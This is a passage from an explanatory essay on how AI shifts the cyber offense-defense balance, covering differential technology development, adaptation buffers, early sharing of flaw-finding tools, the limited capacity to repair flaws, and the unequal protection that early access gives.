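*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that pushing the balance further towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours. The most general proposal for doing so is differential technology development, which Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in a 2022 paper of that name. The paper recommends that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, such as defences or safer substitutes. For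 example, a system that detects new viruses would prevent more harm if it were ready two years before AI could design such viruses than two years after.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that stopping dangerous abilities from spreading gets harder as costs fall and would need increasingly intrusive controls. She wanted governments and companies to use the time before an ability becomes widespread to prepare for it. She called this time an "adaptation buffer", and it closely resembles Heim and Pilz's "critical period".

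The length of this interval limits what defenders can do with it. The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. That is enough time for a fix like PHP's, which took its developers ten weeks once they had made it a priority. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, so that work has to start before anyone has found an attack on it.

Because of the performance effect, large developers usually have the strongest tools first and can give defenders a head start by sharing them. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).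 Some of the signatories sell security products, but the measured growth in models' hacking ability supports the warning.

Finding flaws doesn't help much unless somebody has time to fix them. If developers could repair 1,000 of those 10,000 flaws a month (an invented rate), they would need ten months, and attackers might have comparable tools before the repairs were finished. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Between July and October, besides the real reports, they had to deal with more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Research that makes AI better at writing and testing repairs would probably help them more than research that makes it better at finding flaws.

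Critics of differential development often object that nobody can reliably tell protective research from dangerous research in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which attackers can use too. One rough test is who could use the result. Only people who can change a system can repair it or replace it with a verified version, but anyone can use a working attack. By this test, verification looks protective and the PHP demonstration looks dangerous, but without the demonstration, the flaw might have gone unrepaired for another two years.

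Early access also gives power to whoever receives it, which is a milder form of the problem with a protective first superintelligence. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks other countries' codes, so if it learns of every weakness first, it can exploit some before anyone fixes them. Companies can misuse early access too. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* complains that some people with privileged knowledge of the PHP flaws raced to announce them first, which left everyone without early access exposed. Telling fewer people makes a leak less likely, but it leaves out more of those who need protection.

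Those left out are often the least able to defend themselves. A large bank with a security team may find and fix nearly all its flaws, which would put it near the bottom of the earlier table, where better tools help the defender. A small hospital with old software and no security staff may still be near the top. The same research could make the bank safer and the hospital less safe, and criminals who can no longer rob the bank may turn to the hospital. The hospital would gain most from protection that needs no work from its staff, such as automatic updates or a hosting company that installs the fixes.
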